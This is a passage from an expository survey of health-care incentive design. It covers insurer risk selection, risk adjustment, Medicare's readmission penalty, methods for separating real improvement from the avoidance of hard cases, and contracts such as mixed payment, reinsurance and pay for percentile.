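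A more specific test comes from a disease category that combined breast, prostate and colorectal cancer, although breast cancer cost about $1,900 a year less to treat than prostate cancer. After the change, women in this category became more likely to join private plans, but men did not. One would expect this if insurers were attracting people who cost less than their diagnosis suggested, though Brown and colleagues could not establish how insurers did it.

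### Challenges to the finding

The study had fewer than 500 switchers from the years after the change, and later findings conflict about what happened next. McWilliams and colleagues found that selection had fallen by 2007 and 2008. MedPAC examined all Medicare beneficiaries in those two years and found almost as much selection within risk scores as Brown and colleagues had. Newhouse, Price and colleagues (2015), in *How much favorable selection is left in Medicare Advantage*, conclude that Medicare's stricter rules from 2004 onwards markedly reduced overpayment due to selection. They think at least some of what remained came from lasting differences between private plans and traditional Medicare rather than new tactics by insurers.

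A rise in overall payment may explain part of the disagreement. Brown and colleagues estimate that, before any selection, Medicare paid insurers 104% of traditional Medicare's costs in 2001–2003 and 113% to 114% in 2007–2009. At the higher rate, insurers could profit from many more people, so they had less reason to be selective.

*The Comparative Advantage of Medicare Advantage* (Newhouse, Landrum and colleagues, 2018) examined members of two national insurers and found little selection between diseases in 2012 and 2013. This is evidence that insurers were not avoiding whole categories of patient, but they may still have attracted the cheaper patients within each category.

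Recent studies still find selection after risk adjustment, including those by Humana's researchers, whose estimates are lower. Bozzi and colleagues estimated about 5%, which would rise by around 3 percentage points if they did not account for members' location and type of plan. Selection among people with the same risk score therefore seems to have persisted, but the claim that better adjustment increased overpayments is much less well supported.

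Updating the formula can make the problem worse, because Medicare calculates the payment for each diagnosis from the costs of people in traditional Medicare. Suppose 100 people have a disease. Half cost $6,000 each to treat and half cost $14,000, so Medicare pays $10,000 for each. If 30 of the cheaper people join private plans, the average cost of those who remain in traditional Medicare rises to about $11,700. Medicare then raises its payment to that level, even for the people who cost $6,000. Brown and colleagues suggest instead cutting the payment for any disease whose patients start leaving traditional Medicare.

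### Choosing payments for their incentives

In *Optimal Risk Adjustment in Markets with Adverse Selection* (2000, reprinted 2017), Glazer and McGuire had already questioned the usual method of setting payments to insurers. They argued that the formula should give insurers a reason to offer good care, even if it then predicts costs less accurately. *Risk Selection, Risk Adjustment and Choice* explains that insurers in their model cannot refuse people but can influence who joins by making some services better than others.

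Suppose half the population is sick and costs $10,000 a person, while the other half is healthy and costs $4,000. Doctors record a certain diagnosis for 80% of the sick and 20% of the healthy.

| | Payments that match average costs | Payments that remove the incentive |
|---|---|---|
| For a person with the diagnosis | $8,800 | $12,000 |
| For a person without it | $5,200 | $2,000 |
| Average for a sick person | $8,080 | $10,000 |
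| Average for a healthy person | $5,920 | $4,000 |

Both sets of payments cost the government the same in total. Under the usual method, an insurer loses an average of $1,920 on each sick person, so it has a reason to deter sick people by providing poor specialist care. Exaggerating the difference between the payments corrects for the imperfect diagnosis, and the insurer breaks even on both groups.

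The correction is risky if insurers can identify individuals or influence their records. Under it, a healthy person with the diagnosis would yield a profit of $8,000 instead of $4,800, and recording the diagnosis for one more person would be worth $10,000 instead of $3,600. The argument for the correction is strongest where insurers can shape their services but not the diagnoses.

Many sets of payments may satisfy these conditions when a formula includes several characteristics. Glazer and McGuire (2002) therefore proposed choosing the set that explains as much of the predictable variation in costs as possible.

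Constrained regression, which van Kleef, McGuire and colleagues (2016) describe in *Improving risk equalization with constrained regression*, is a more practical version of the idea. The analyst fits the model as usual but requires the total overpayment or underpayment for a chosen group to equal a fixed amount, such as zero. The group does not need to appear in the payment formula. According to *Risk Adjustment in Health Insurance Markets*, regulators can use this method to correct payments for people whose poor health shows up only in a survey, or for people with high past spending without rewarding insurers for spending more. However, *Incorporating self-reported health measures in risk equalization through constrained regression* notes that the method makes payments less accurate for some groups that the formula does include.

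### Adjusting for poverty

A patient who goes home to a cold flat and cannot afford medicine is more likely to return to hospital, however good the care was. If the benchmark ignores poverty, hospitals have a reason to avoid poor patients, and the hospitals that do treat them may lose money they need. But if poor patients do worse because their hospitals are worse, adjusting for poverty can excuse bad care.

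Suppose poor patients return to hospital 2 percentage points more often than other patients in the same hospital, and hospitals in poor areas give worse care, which adds 4 points to every patient's risk. If poor and better-off patients mostly use different hospitals, a simple model will attribute nearly all of the 6-point difference to poverty and remove it from the hospitals' scores. A model based on differences between patients within the same hospital would adjust for only the 2 points. Medicare's readmission penalty compares hospitals that have similar shares of patients on Medicaid, which protects hospitals in poor areas but can also hide a fault they all share.

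When the government pays insurers, the main concern is whether they lose money on poor members. Van de Ven and van Kleef describe a Dutch model in which adding socio-economic characteristics raised R² only from 0.3438 to 0.3440, but such a small change can still matter. If people's yearly costs have a standard deviation of $12,000, removing a $300 loss on each person in the poorest fifth, and the matching $75 gain on each of the others, raises R² by less than 0.0002. Yet before the change, an insurer with 100,000 poor members would have been losing $30 million a year on them.

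Adjustment can also reduce payments for the poor. If they see doctors less often than they need to, a model fitted to past spending will predict low costs for them, and an insurer that gave them proper care would lose money. To avoid this, a payer can change the spending data before fitting the model, so that payments reflect the care people should have received.

### Machine-learned models

Brown and colleagues suggest that Medicare could reduce selection by letting the value of a diagnosis vary with characteristics such as sex. In an ordinary regression, the analyst has to specify each combination, such as women with cancer. Machine-learning methods can search thousands of combinations, which could remove some of the errors that insurers exploit.

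These methods cannot recover unrecorded facts, so a frail patient whose file looks ordinary would remain a hard case. Insurers can also apply the methods to their own records, which may be more detailed than the government's. A model that uses more of the record gives hospitals and insurers more entries to inflate. Surgeons who already distrust a short list of risk factors may also find a more complicated model harder to check.

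Leaving income out of such a model would not settle the argument over poverty either, because a patient's address or missed appointments could serve as proxies for poverty. The model could then adjust for poverty without anyone having decided that it should.

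## Separating better work from easier cases

When scores rise after a payer starts rewarding results, agents may have done better work, taken easier cases, or both. Researchers have tried several ways to measure how much each contributed.

### Splitting a score

Suppose an agent succeeds with 95% of easy cases and 70% of hard ones, and that 60% of the cases are easy.

| | Success on easy cases | Success on hard cases | Share of easy cases | Score |
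|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 95% | 70% | 60% | 85% |
| Easier mix, same work | 95% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| Easier mix, better work | 95% | 75% | 80% | 91% |
| Same mix, better work | 95% | 75% | 60% | 87% |

If both the mix and the work change, the score rises by 6 points. Adding up over the two types of case,

change in score = Σ (old share × change in success rate) + Σ (change in share × new success rate)

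Better work contributes 0.4 × 5 = 2 points, and the easier mix contributes 0.2 × 95 − 0.2 × 75 = 4. An analyst could equally weight the improvement by the new shares and value the change in mix at the old success rates, which would credit better work with 1 point and the mix with 5. The answers differ because an improvement on hard cases matters less once the agent has fewer of them. The old shares are the natural choice for estimating how much better the original mix of patients would now do.

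This works only if the records show how hard each case is. Suppose the hard cases are of two kinds that look identical in the records, half with an 80% chance of success and half with a 60% chance. The agent now takes 20 hard cases in every 100, but picks 15 of the first kind and 5 of the second. Success on hard cases rises to 75% and the score to 91%, as in the third row of the table. The formula would still attribute 2 points to better work, although the agent's work has not improved.

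### Counting the refused patients

A researcher can avoid this mistake by following everyone who might have become a case, as Dranove and colleagues did with heart-attack patients. Suppose the agent began with 400 patients and now keeps all 240 easy ones but only 60 of the 160 hard ones, chosen as above. If 40 of the 100 refused patients do well anyway, 313 of the original 400 do well, or 78%, down from 85%. The agent's own score, which counts only the 300 patients kept, rises to 91%.

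The agent must have no influence over who belongs to the group. Heart attacks meet this requirement fairly well, but a disease that doctors can diagnose more or less freely does not. The group may also be so large that a real effect is hard to detect. Only about 13% of Dranove and colleagues' heart-attack patients had a bypass, so if surgeons had saved an extra 5 in every 100 bypass patients, survival in the whole group would have risen by only about 0.65 percentage points.

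### New Hampshire's psychiatric patients

Another approach is to compare the same patient's treatment before and after a change in payment. In January 1989 New Hampshire's Medicaid program stopped reimbursing hospitals' costs for psychiatric patients and began paying a fixed sum per stay, based on the diagnosis. To encourage private hospitals to take patients from the state psychiatric hospital, it paid more to hospitals with specialized units. For schizophrenia, a hospital with a secure unit received about $7,000 and one that used ordinary medical beds received about $2,200.

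*Hospital response to prospective payment* (Ellis and McGuire, 1996) divided prospective payment's effect on length of stay into three parts. Hospitals might treat a given patient for less time (treatment), admit sicker or healthier patients (selection), or gain patients from hospitals that usually kept people for longer or shorter periods (market share).

The average stay fell by 10.3 days among Medicaid patients and rose by 0.1 days among other psychiatric patients, whose hospitals were paid as before. This comparison suggests a large effect, but the fall shrinks to about 4.5 days without the first six months of data, when stays at the state hospital were unusually long. State officials attributed the later drop there to new management.

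Ellis and McGuire estimated the treatment effect from 1,265 private hospital stays by people admitted more than once, allowing for lasting differences between patients and between hospitals. Stays at the secure units fell by 6.5 days for the same patient. The simple average fell by only 3.8 days, because these units were also admitting sicker patients.

| | Change in average stay, in days | Treatment | Selection | Market share |
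|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure units | −3.8 | −6.5 | +2.7 | |
| Other psychiatric units | +1.0 | 0 | +1.0 | |
| Ordinary medical beds | −3.0 | 0 | −3.0 | |
| State hospital | −1.2 | 0 | −1.2 | |
| All hospitals | −4.5 | −1.8 | +0.3 | −3.0 |

Most of the overall fall came from patients moving out of the state hospital, whose share of admissions dropped from about two-thirds to one-third. Selection had little effect on the total, but a considerable effect within each kind of hospital.

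The selection figures are the least secure, because they are what remained after Ellis and McGuire subtracted the treatment effect. They set that effect to zero at the other private hospitals, where their estimates were positive but imprecise. They also assumed that a patient was equally ill at each admission, and they had an average of only 2.9 admissions per patient to work from. A shorter stay is also not necessarily better care. Short stays became longer and long stays shorter, which fits Ellis's later model of hospitals that compete for profitable patients and skimp on costly ones.

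### Bad luck before a penalty

Comparisons over time can also mislead when a payer penalizes agents for bad results. A hospital whose usual readmission rate is 20% might record 23% in an unlucky year, receive a penalty, and return to 20% without changing anything. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

*Association Between Financial Incentives in Medicare's Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program* found that hospitals facing larger penalties in 2016 improved more by 2019, but that about a third of this relationship was due to regression to the mean. Hospitals that had faced no penalty got worse by 4% to 7%, as expected if some had been lucky at first. Comparing the two groups without adjusting for luck in both would therefore exaggerate the benefit of the penalty.

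### Better care or fewer admissions

Under Medicare's readmission penalty, a hospital can improve its rate if fewer discharged patients return or if it admits a smaller share of those who do. Suppose a hospital discharges 1,000 patients, of whom 250 return to the emergency department within 30 days and 200 are readmitted. Later, 240 return and the hospital readmits 180. At the old admission rate of 80%, the 10 fewer returns would have reduced readmissions by 8. The remaining reduction of 12 is due to the hospital admitting only 75% of the patients who return.

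Gupta (2021), in *Impacts of Performance Pay for Hospitals*, used Medicare records to make a similar distinction. He compared hospitals that expected different penalties and estimated that the penalty caused two-thirds of the fall in readmissions. About half of the decrease caused by the penalty came from better care, and the rest came from hospitals being more selective about which returning patients they admitted. Better care in response to the penalty therefore accounts for roughly a third of the total fall.

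A summary of an earlier version, *The Impacts of Performance Pay for Hospitals* (2018), describes how Gupta tested whether the penalty was responsible. He estimated each hospital's expected penalty from its past readmissions and used instrumental variables to reduce the problem of regression to the mean. Before the penalty began, readmissions had followed similar trends at hospitals that would later face stronger and weaker incentives. Gupta also found no significant effect on readmissions between days 31 and 60, which did not count towards the penalty.

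The evidence for selective admission comes from comparing two groups of returning patients in the emergency department. When a patient returns, only the hospital that first discharged them can be penalized. Hospitals became much less likely to readmit their own patients within 30 days, but not patients whom another hospital had discharged. They seem to have done this largely by keeping their own patients under observation. Neither a general improvement in medicine nor Medicare's audits of short stays would easily explain this difference. Wright and colleagues found that the penalty had little effect on observation stays overall, but a change limited to returning patients might be too small to appear in their totals.

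Gupta found that deaths after heart attacks fell, so the penalty may have helped heart-attack patients on average. But an earlier version of *Impacts of Performance Pay for Hospitals* reported suggestive evidence that returning patients were harmed when hospitals chose not to admit them. Both could be true, since the patients who benefited from better care could be different from those who were sent home.

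It is less clear what the better care consisted of. In an online appendix, Gupta (2020) reports that heart-attack patients received more attention from doctors and more angioplasty. Pneumonia patients received less intensive treatment, though hospitals followed recommended procedures for them more closely. Hospitals followed recommended procedures less closely for heart failure. Patients did not stay in the hospital longer or make more follow-up visits to primary care doctors. Hospitals may have made changes that do not appear on a bill, such as explaining more carefully how to take medicines at home. If they did not, some of what Gupta counts as better care may have another cause.

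### Did the penalty reduce readmissions at all?

Ziedan and Kaestner (2021), in *Did the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program Reduce Readmissions?*, argue that most earlier comparisons were unreliable. They instead used a regression-kink design, which relies on how the penalty is calculated. A hospital pays nothing for a condition if its adjusted readmission rate is at or below the benchmark, and above that point the penalty rises with the excess. If the penalty changes what hospitals do, a graph of later readmissions against the earlier rate should bend at the benchmark. Ziedan and Kaestner found that the penalty had little effect.

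They also doubt that hospitals could have done much to reduce readmissions. By one MedPAC estimate, only 11% of readmissions are preventable, and hospitals have trouble identifying those patients in advance. About two-thirds of readmissions within 30 days happen after the first week, when the hospital has less influence than the patient's other doctors. More than half of hospitals received a penalty in each of the program's first five years, so many probably expected a penalty whatever they did.

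The kink design could also miss a real effect, because a hospital just below the benchmark may work as hard to stay there as one just above it works to get there. Readmissions could then fall at both without any bend in the graph. If Ziedan and Kaestner are right, there was little improvement for either better care or selection to explain, but their finding does not explain why hospitals started treating their own returning patients differently from other hospitals' patients. That difference is good evidence of selective admission even if Gupta's estimate of the total effect is too high.

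### Results that carry no reward

Researchers can also check results that don't affect an agent's pay. If rewarded results improve and similar unrewarded ones don't, the agent may have moved effort to the rewarded tasks or changed what it records. In *Can you get what you pay for?*, Mullen, Frank and Rosenthal used both rewarded and unrewarded measures of quality to compare medical groups with a control group before and after an insurer introduced performance pay. They found neither a major improvement nor notable disruption of care.

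An unrewarded measure is especially useful when professionals report their own results. Maine began paying providers of addiction treatment partly on performance, and it relied on clinicians to report their clients' outcomes. *Separating the True Effect from Gaming in Incentive‐Based Contracts in Health Care* (Lu, 1999) treats the client's real outcome as something nobody observes directly. Clinicians' reports depend on that outcome and on any exaggeration, while an objective measure depends on the outcome but not on what clinicians report.

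Suppose that, before the contract, if one clinic's reported abstinence rate was 10 percentage points higher than another's, 5 fewer of its clients in every 100 returned for treatment. After the contract, reported abstinence rises by 12 points, but only 2 fewer clients in 100 return. At that earlier ratio, 2 fewer returns correspond to a real improvement of about 4 points, so the other 8 points look like gaming.

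Lu's actual model combines several measures, none of which has to be perfect. With it, Lu found evidence of gaming in Maine that held up in most of Lu's checks. In *Financial Incentives and Gaming in Alcohol Treatment*, Lu and Ma (2006) later looked for misreporting more directly, using two sets of data on about 700 episodes of alcohol treatment.

This method distinguishes real outcomes from exaggerated ones, but a clinic can achieve real outcomes by choosing easier clients. If Maine's clinics had turned away the heaviest drinkers, both abstinence and the objective measure would have improved. To tell this apart from better care, a researcher would also need to know who had asked for treatment.

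### Surgeons who learned their own results

Pennsylvania's report cards gave surgeons two reasons to change. A surgeon with a bad score might lose patients, and might also learn from the score that other surgeons were getting better results. A surgeon who wants to do good work has a reason to act on that comparison even if no patient reads the report.

Kolstad (2013), in *Information and Quality When Motivation Is Intrinsic*, separated surgeons' intrinsic motivation from their profit motive using information about their performance that was new to them but unrelated to patients' demand. Surgeons' response to this information was about four times as large as their response to profit. This is evidence that measuring results can improve surgery even when surgeons aren't paid for those results.

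Kolstad's result does not establish how much of the improvement came from easier cases. A surgeon embarrassed by a bad score might practise a difficult technique or decline the next frail patient, and either could lower the death rate. Dranove and colleagues found that bypass surgery in Pennsylvania and New York shifted towards healthier patients in the same period. The two results are compatible, since some surgeons may have improved while also choosing patients more carefully.

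### Assigning cases or pay at random

If a clinic assigns each new patient to a doctor by lottery, the doctors' case mixes differ only by chance. Researchers can then compare the doctors' work directly, as long as they count each patient under the doctor first assigned, even if that doctor refused or transferred the patient. A rota can work almost as well if patients cannot choose when to arrive.

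Patients who use more than one hospital offer a weaker substitute. *Association of the New Peer Group–Stratified Method With the Reclassification of Penalty* describes a study by Krumholz and co-workers of people admitted twice with similar diagnoses, once to a hospital in the best quarter for readmissions and once to a hospital in the worst quarter. They were more likely to be readmitted after the stay at the worse hospital, which suggests that differences in readmission rates partly reflect the hospitals themselves. But people do not choose hospitals at random, and some may have changed hospital because their illness had changed.

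Randomly choosing which agents receive performance pay makes the groups with and without it alike at the start, so a later difference in scores is probably an effect of the pay. But the pay may have led agents to select easier cases instead of doing better work. Medicare's randomized IOTA program for kidney transplants could help distinguish the two, because national records cover patients on the waiting list as well as those who receive a kidney.

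### The data each design needs

| Design | Data needed | What the researcher must assume |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting the score by type of case | Each case's difficulty, recorded in the same way throughout | Cases of the same recorded type are equally hard |
| Following everyone at risk | A list of potential cases that the agent did not compile, with later results for all of them | The agent cannot affect who is on the list |
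| Before and after, with a comparison group | Several years of results for both groups before the pay changed | The groups would otherwise have followed similar trends |
| Same patient under both payment rules | Patient identifiers and repeated treatment | The patient's condition did not change systematically |
| Random assignment of cases | The original assignments and results for every assigned case | Cases stay linked to the agent first chosen |
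| Unrewarded results | A measure the agent cannot alter, from before and after | It would respond to real improvement |

These designs can require many records. Gupta had Medicare's claims from 2006 to 2014, including emergency visits that did not end in admission. When he repeated some of the analysis with a random 20% of patients, the standard errors grew by 50% to 100%, and some effects were no longer statistically significant. He also left out hospitals with fewer than 50 relevant cases over three years because their rates were too noisy.

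Some researchers have compared penalized hospitals with "critical access" hospitals, which are exempt from the penalty. Gupta objects that these are a poor comparison group because they are mostly small rural hospitals with at most 25 acute-care beds, Medicare pays them differently, and they treat only about 8% of patients.

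## Contracts that counter the avoidance of hard cases

Payers can also change the contract by sharing the cost of each case, paying more for hard ones, or limiting the agent's freedom to choose cases. Each design counters some kinds of selection but not others, and researchers have tested only a few in practice.

### Mixed payment

A hospital on a fixed payment bears the full cost of every extra day of care, while the patient gets all the benefit. Ellis and McGuire (1986), in *Provider Behavior Under Prospective Reimbursement*, proposed paying

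*R* = *a* + *rC*

where *R* is the payment for a patient, *a* a fixed sum, *C* the cost of the patient's care, and *r* the share of that cost the payer reimburses.

The best value of *r*, the share of costs reimbursed, depends on how much the doctor values the patient's benefit relative to the hospital's profit. Suppose the doctor values a dollar of benefit to the patient as much as α dollars of profit for the hospital. The hospital pays 1 − *r* of each extra dollar of care, so the doctor stops when the next dollar would bring a benefit of (1 − *r*)/α. Care should stop when the next dollar brings a dollar of benefit, which happens if *r* = 1 − α. Under a fixed payment (*r* = 0), a doctor with an α of 0.6 stops when another dollar of care would still bring $1.67 of benefit. If 40% of costs are reimbursed, the same doctor continues until another dollar of care brings only $1 of benefit.

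The mixed payment formula is meant to prevent skimping, but it also weakens the motive to refuse patients. In the earlier example of two competing hospitals, a fixed $10,000 covered both mildly and severely ill patients.

| | Cost of care | Profit at a fixed $10,000 | Profit at $6,000 plus 40% of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly ill | $6,000 | +$4,000 | +$2,400 |
| Severely ill | $14,000 | −$4,000 | −$2,400 |

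The hospital still loses money on a severely ill patient, but less of it. Ellis and McGuire add that a smaller fixed sum gives hospitals less reason to admit people who barely need hospital care, or to record a diagnosis that pays more. They cite an estimate that changes in recording explained about three-quarters of the rise between 1981 and 1984 in hospitals' case-mix index, a measure of how costly their patients are expected to be.

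The disadvantage is waste, because the hospital now keeps only 60 cents of each dollar it saves. It also has a reason to overstate its costs. Another problem is that the value of α is unknown. Ellis and McGuire suggest estimating it by comparing how much care doctors cut when hospitals bear the cost with how much well-informed patients would cut if they paid for it themselves. But they had little evidence on how doctors respond.

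A Dutch reform offers a rough test of the same idea, applied to results instead of costs. From 2002 the Dutch benefits agency hired private firms to find work for unemployed and disabled people. It typically paid half the price as a fixed sum and half when a client got a job, then gradually moved some groups of clients to contracts that paid only for jobs. *Cream Skimming, Parking, and Other Intended and Unintended Effects* (Koning and Heinrich, 2013) compared these groups with the others, using records of 243,830 people.

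Paying only for results got more of the readily employable clients into work, but it did not help clients with poorer prospects or make the jobs last longer. Where a firm had a small group of clients, and so a greater risk of earning nothing, Koning and Heinrich found more selection and signs of skimping, known in job programmes as parking. They inferred parking from how quickly successful clients found work, since they could not see how firms divided their time. The agency also kept most of the hardest groups on mixed contracts, so the study provides little evidence of how full payment by results would have affected them.

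### Reinsurance for very costly cases

Under reinsurance, someone else pays part of a case's cost above a threshold. Suppose an insurer receives $10,000 for each member, and a government fund pays 80% of any member's costs above $100,000. If a member's care costs $300,000, the insurer loses $130,000 instead of $290,000. But it still loses $50,000 a year on a member with a chronic illness whose care costs $60,000 every year. Reinsurance therefore protects insurers against rare, very high costs and gives them less reason to deter people likely to incur them. It doesn't reduce their reason to deter people whose costs are predictably high but below the threshold.

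Medicare's fixed hospital payments included a similar provision from early on. Under the mid-1980s rules, as Ellis and McGuire describe them, a hospital received extra money when a stay exceeded the typical length for its diagnosis by 20 days or 1.94 standard deviations, whichever was less. The extra payment was about 60% of the average daily cost for each day beyond the cut-off. Unusually expensive stays could also qualify under a second test. Few stays qualified, so Ellis and McGuire expected the policy to affect hospitals' behaviour less than mixed payment would.

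A length-of-stay threshold also gives a hospital a reason to keep patients past it if their later days cost the hospital less than the daily supplement.

### Higher pay for hard groups

Suppose £600 of help raises one jobseeker's chance of finding work by 20 percentage points and another's by 10. If a provider earns £4,000 for each job, the help brings in an average of £800 for the first person and £400 for the second, so the provider helps only the first. Doubling the payment for people like the second makes it profitable to help them too.

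However, people like the second may differ in how much they would gain from help. If half would gain 16 points and half only 4, the higher price makes the help worth £1,280 to the provider for each person in one half and £320 for each person in the other. The provider still ignores those who are hardest to place, and the government pays double for the rest, including those who would have found jobs anyway.

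The UK's Work Programme, which ran from 2011 to 2017, paid providers mainly for getting people into lasting work. It divided participants into nine payment groups, largely by the benefit they received, although this was a poor guide to how hard they would be to place. The most a provider could earn for one person ranged from under £4,000 to nearly £14,000, and was highest for some people who had spent years on incapacity benefit. The government's evaluators found that these differences had little influence on whom providers helped, and that staff still gave more attention to people who were nearly ready for work.

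Finer groups would help, but they would also give a provider that can influence which group a client enters more reason to make the client look harder to employ.

### Incentives on whom to enrol

The American job-training agencies that chose when to record their trainees' exits could also choose whom to train, since they had places for only 1% to 3% of the people who were eligible. The Department of Labor tried to influence that choice through the agencies' targets. Courty, Kim and Marschke (2008), in *Curbing cream-skimming*, write the target as

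target = *m*₀ − (*β*₁*x*₁ + *β*₂*x*₂ + …)

where *m*₀ is a national baseline, each *x* is the percentage of an agency's trainees who belong to some group, such as people who never finished high school, and each *β* is the allowance for that group.

Suppose an agency with 100 trainees replaces a high-school graduate who has a 65% chance of a job with a dropout who has a 50% chance. Its expected employment rate falls by 0.15 percentage points. If *β* for dropouts is 0.10, the target falls by only 0.10 points and the agency is worse off. If *β* is 0.20, the target falls by 0.20 points and the agency gains by taking the dropout. This is risk adjustment, but a government that wants agencies to serve more dropouts can set *β* above the average difference in results.

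The allowances made a large difference to agencies' employment targets, which ranged from 37% to 74% in 1993. The department recalculated the allowances every two years, which let Courty and colleagues compare enrolment before and after each change. When the allowance for a group rose, agencies enrolled more people from that group, and the additional trainees did worse than the people agencies usually chose from it.

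One would expect this if agencies had been picking the most promising members of each group and now had to accept less promising ones. In the final version of the study, *Curbing cream-skimming*, Courty, Kim and Marschke (2011) conclude that the incentives reduced creaming between groups but still allowed it within them. The extra trainees' weaker results are partly a success, since the agencies would otherwise have passed these people over.

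Agencies responded to the formula even though it was complicated, with 24 characteristics over the period studied and more than 16 million possible combinations. Courty and colleagues cite earlier research by James Heckman and others in which case workers preferred the applicants with the worst job prospects, so not all agencies were looking for easy cases to begin with. In 2000 a new law replaced the formula with negotiated targets, which led some analysts to worry about creaming and call for the formula's return.

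### Pay for percentile

A school judged on its pass rate gains most from tutoring pupils near the mark. Barlevy and Neal (2011), in *Pay for Percentile*, propose a contract under which every pupil's progress counts. It works as follows:

1. At the start of the year, officials place each pupil in a comparison set with pupils elsewhere who have the same starting score and similar classrooms.
2. At the end of the year, everyone takes a test.
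3. Each pupil receives a percentile, which is the share of the comparison set that the pupil equalled or beat.
4. The teacher's index is the sum of these percentiles over the whole class.
5. The teacher receives a base salary plus a bonus proportional to the index.

In the earlier example, tutoring was worth 5 marks to each of three pupils, while luck shifted scores with a standard deviation of 8. Suppose pupils in the same comparison set differ only by luck.

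| Pupil | Expected score without tutoring | Gain in chance of passing at 50 | Gain in average percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 65 | 2.4 points | about 17 points |
| Borderline | 47 | 24.5 points | about 17 points |
| Far below | 30 | 2.4 points | about 17 points |

The bonus compares each pupil with others who would be expected to do equally well with the same teaching, and treats each comparison as a contest. Barlevy and Neal show that the prize for a win should be *R*/*h*(0), where *R* is the value to society of one more unit of teaching and *h*(0) is the amount by which that unit raises a pupil's chance of winning an even contest. Another unit of teaching then earns the teacher *h*(0) × *R*/*h*(0) = *R*, its value to society.

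The proof assumes that luck plays a large enough part in the results and that teachers are equally able, or at least don't know how they compare with their rivals. If they do know, they will all put in less effort than they should, although a larger bonus may correct some of this. If classmates affect one another's learning, officials have to compare classes with the same mix of pupils. Exact matches are rarely available, so officials would have to estimate the percentiles statistically, which works best in a large school system.

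Because only ranks matter, officials can set a completely new test each year without putting the scores on a common scale. Teachers then gain less from drilling pupils in last year's questions. Ranks do not measure whether pupils in general are learning more, so Barlevy and Neal would use a separate test, with no reward attached, for that. They also warn that making teachers in the same school compete could discourage them from helping one another.

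The scheme does not stop cheating or make teachers value skills that the test leaves out. It also does not remove every hard case. A pupil whose parents are separating may fall behind others with the same starting score, and a teacher who knows this would rather teach someone else. A school that controls the first test has a reason to keep starting scores low. Officials also need a rule for pupils who miss the second test. Giving them a percentile of zero would remove the gain from keeping them at home.

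Field trials have mostly been encouraging. In *Pay by Design*, researchers randomly assigned teachers in 216 schools in western China to a bonus for their class's average score, a bonus for its average gain, or pay for percentile. Teachers on pay for percentile got better results than those on either simpler scheme. They also taught more intensively, and pupils at all levels of the class benefited.

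*The impact of pay-for-percentile incentive on low-achieving students in rural China* describes a trial in which teachers were paid more for progress by weaker pupils. Scores rose by 0.10 standard deviations on average and by 0.15 among low achievers. But in a trial in 180 Tanzanian primary schools, a simpler scheme that paid teachers as pupils reached each of several levels did at least as well as pay for percentile. Having several levels leaves fewer pupils far from the next one than a single pass mark would, and teachers may find the scheme easier to understand than pay for percentile.

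### Duties to accept and assigned cases

A payer or regulator can also forbid refusals. Under the "cab-rank rule", barristers in England and Wales must accept a case in their field, however unpopular the client, if they are available and offered a proper fee. The rule does not oblige them to work under a conditional fee, which pays only if the client wins, so they can still refuse a weak case offered on those terms.

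Open enrolment similarly requires some schools and insurers to accept applicants, though Medicare Advantage insurers can still design their plans to deter people who are expensive to cover. A duty to accept is hard to enforce when refusal involves judgement, because a surgeon can say that an operation is too dangerous.

Assigning cases to professionals removes their discretion to turn down hard ones. Galanter (1998), in *Anyone Can Fall Down a Manhole*, mentions a system in which injury claimants and defendants would draw their lawyers at random from a pool. He raised it as a possible remedy for lawyers who fight too hard for their clients, but it would also stop lawyers from picking the best claims. The drawback is that hard cases would no longer go to the people best able to handle them. If surgeons were assigned at random, a patient with a failing heart would be as likely as any other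 patient to get the weakest one.

The Dutch benefits agency used a milder version. Firms bid for a type of client, such as unemployed people over 50, knowing the expected number and the terms but not which people the agency would later assign them. Firms could send back clients they considered unsuitable, but knew that returning many would hurt their chances of another contract. They returned 2.8% of clients in 2002 and 1.3% in 2005. Koning and Heinrich estimate that paying only for results raised the share returned by about 0.6 percentage points, a small increase for such a strong incentive.

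Skimping is harder to prevent than refusal, because a firm that has to keep a client can still do nothing for them. Koning and Heinrich note a concern that this practice, known as parking, had replaced refusal in Britain and Australia, where firms could not return clients, though the evidence was largely anecdotal. A duty to accept clients works better with mixed payment, which makes the accepted cases less of a burden.

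### Fixing the denominator first

Another approach is to let agents refuse cases but still count the results of those cases. The payer lists the cases before the agent chooses among them, and the agent's score covers every case on the list.

In the earlier example, Surgeon B stopped operating on 300 high-risk patients out of 400, and B's published death rate fell from 4% to 1% regardless of what happened to the patients B turned away. If the state instead counted deaths among all 400 patients referred to B, the rate would rise to 15.25% if nobody else operated and 60 of the 300 died. It would fall to 2.5% if B sent the 300 to a specialist who lost only 9. Counting every referred patient penalizes harmful refusals and rewards good referrals without requiring anyone to judge the surgeon's motives.

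Paying a surgeon by the outcomes of every patient on a list, including those she refers elsewhere, makes her answerable for other people's work and therefore for more luck. A patient may do badly even after she refers them to an excellent hospital. Surgeons can respond by influencing who gets onto the list, for instance by letting referring doctors know that they don't welcome difficult patients. The list therefore has to start before the surgeon can influence it, and someone else has to keep it. Measures of how often transplant centres accept organ offers also count the cases turned down, but they assess decisions instead of results.

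British family doctors could exclude patients from their targets because some patients should not count toward them. New York took the opposite approach to a fixed denominator by excluding patients in shock from the count, so that treating these hard cases carried no penalty. Such an exclusion also removes the reward for treating them well.

### Scores that count for less over time

Codman thought that surgeons with secure reputations should perform desperate operations. Fong (2007), in *Evaluating Skilled Experts*, reaches a related idea with a mathematical model. In the model, a regulator can score surgeons and revoke their licences, but cannot change their pay. Each surgeon is either good or bad and knows which, but the regulator sees only results, which depend partly on luck. Both kinds of surgeon can improve their results by avoiding risky patients. This harms the patients if the surgeon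 is good, but helps them if the surgeon is bad, because they are then better off with another surgeon or treatment.

The best contract for a good surgeon keeps a running score. When the score is low, each new result changes it a lot, and the surgeon avoids risky patients. When the score is higher, each result changes it less, and the surgeon treats everyone. The surgeon gets tenure if the score reaches the top, after which results no longer count, and loses their licence if it reaches the bottom.

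Good surgeons still avoid risky cases in the low range, even though Fong assumes that they care only about patients. Avoiding these cases for a while makes a good surgeon easier to tell from a bad one, which benefits later patients. Bad surgeons receive a different contract, which encourages them to avoid risky patients. If training could make them good, they instead do a fixed period of supervised practice during which their results don't count.

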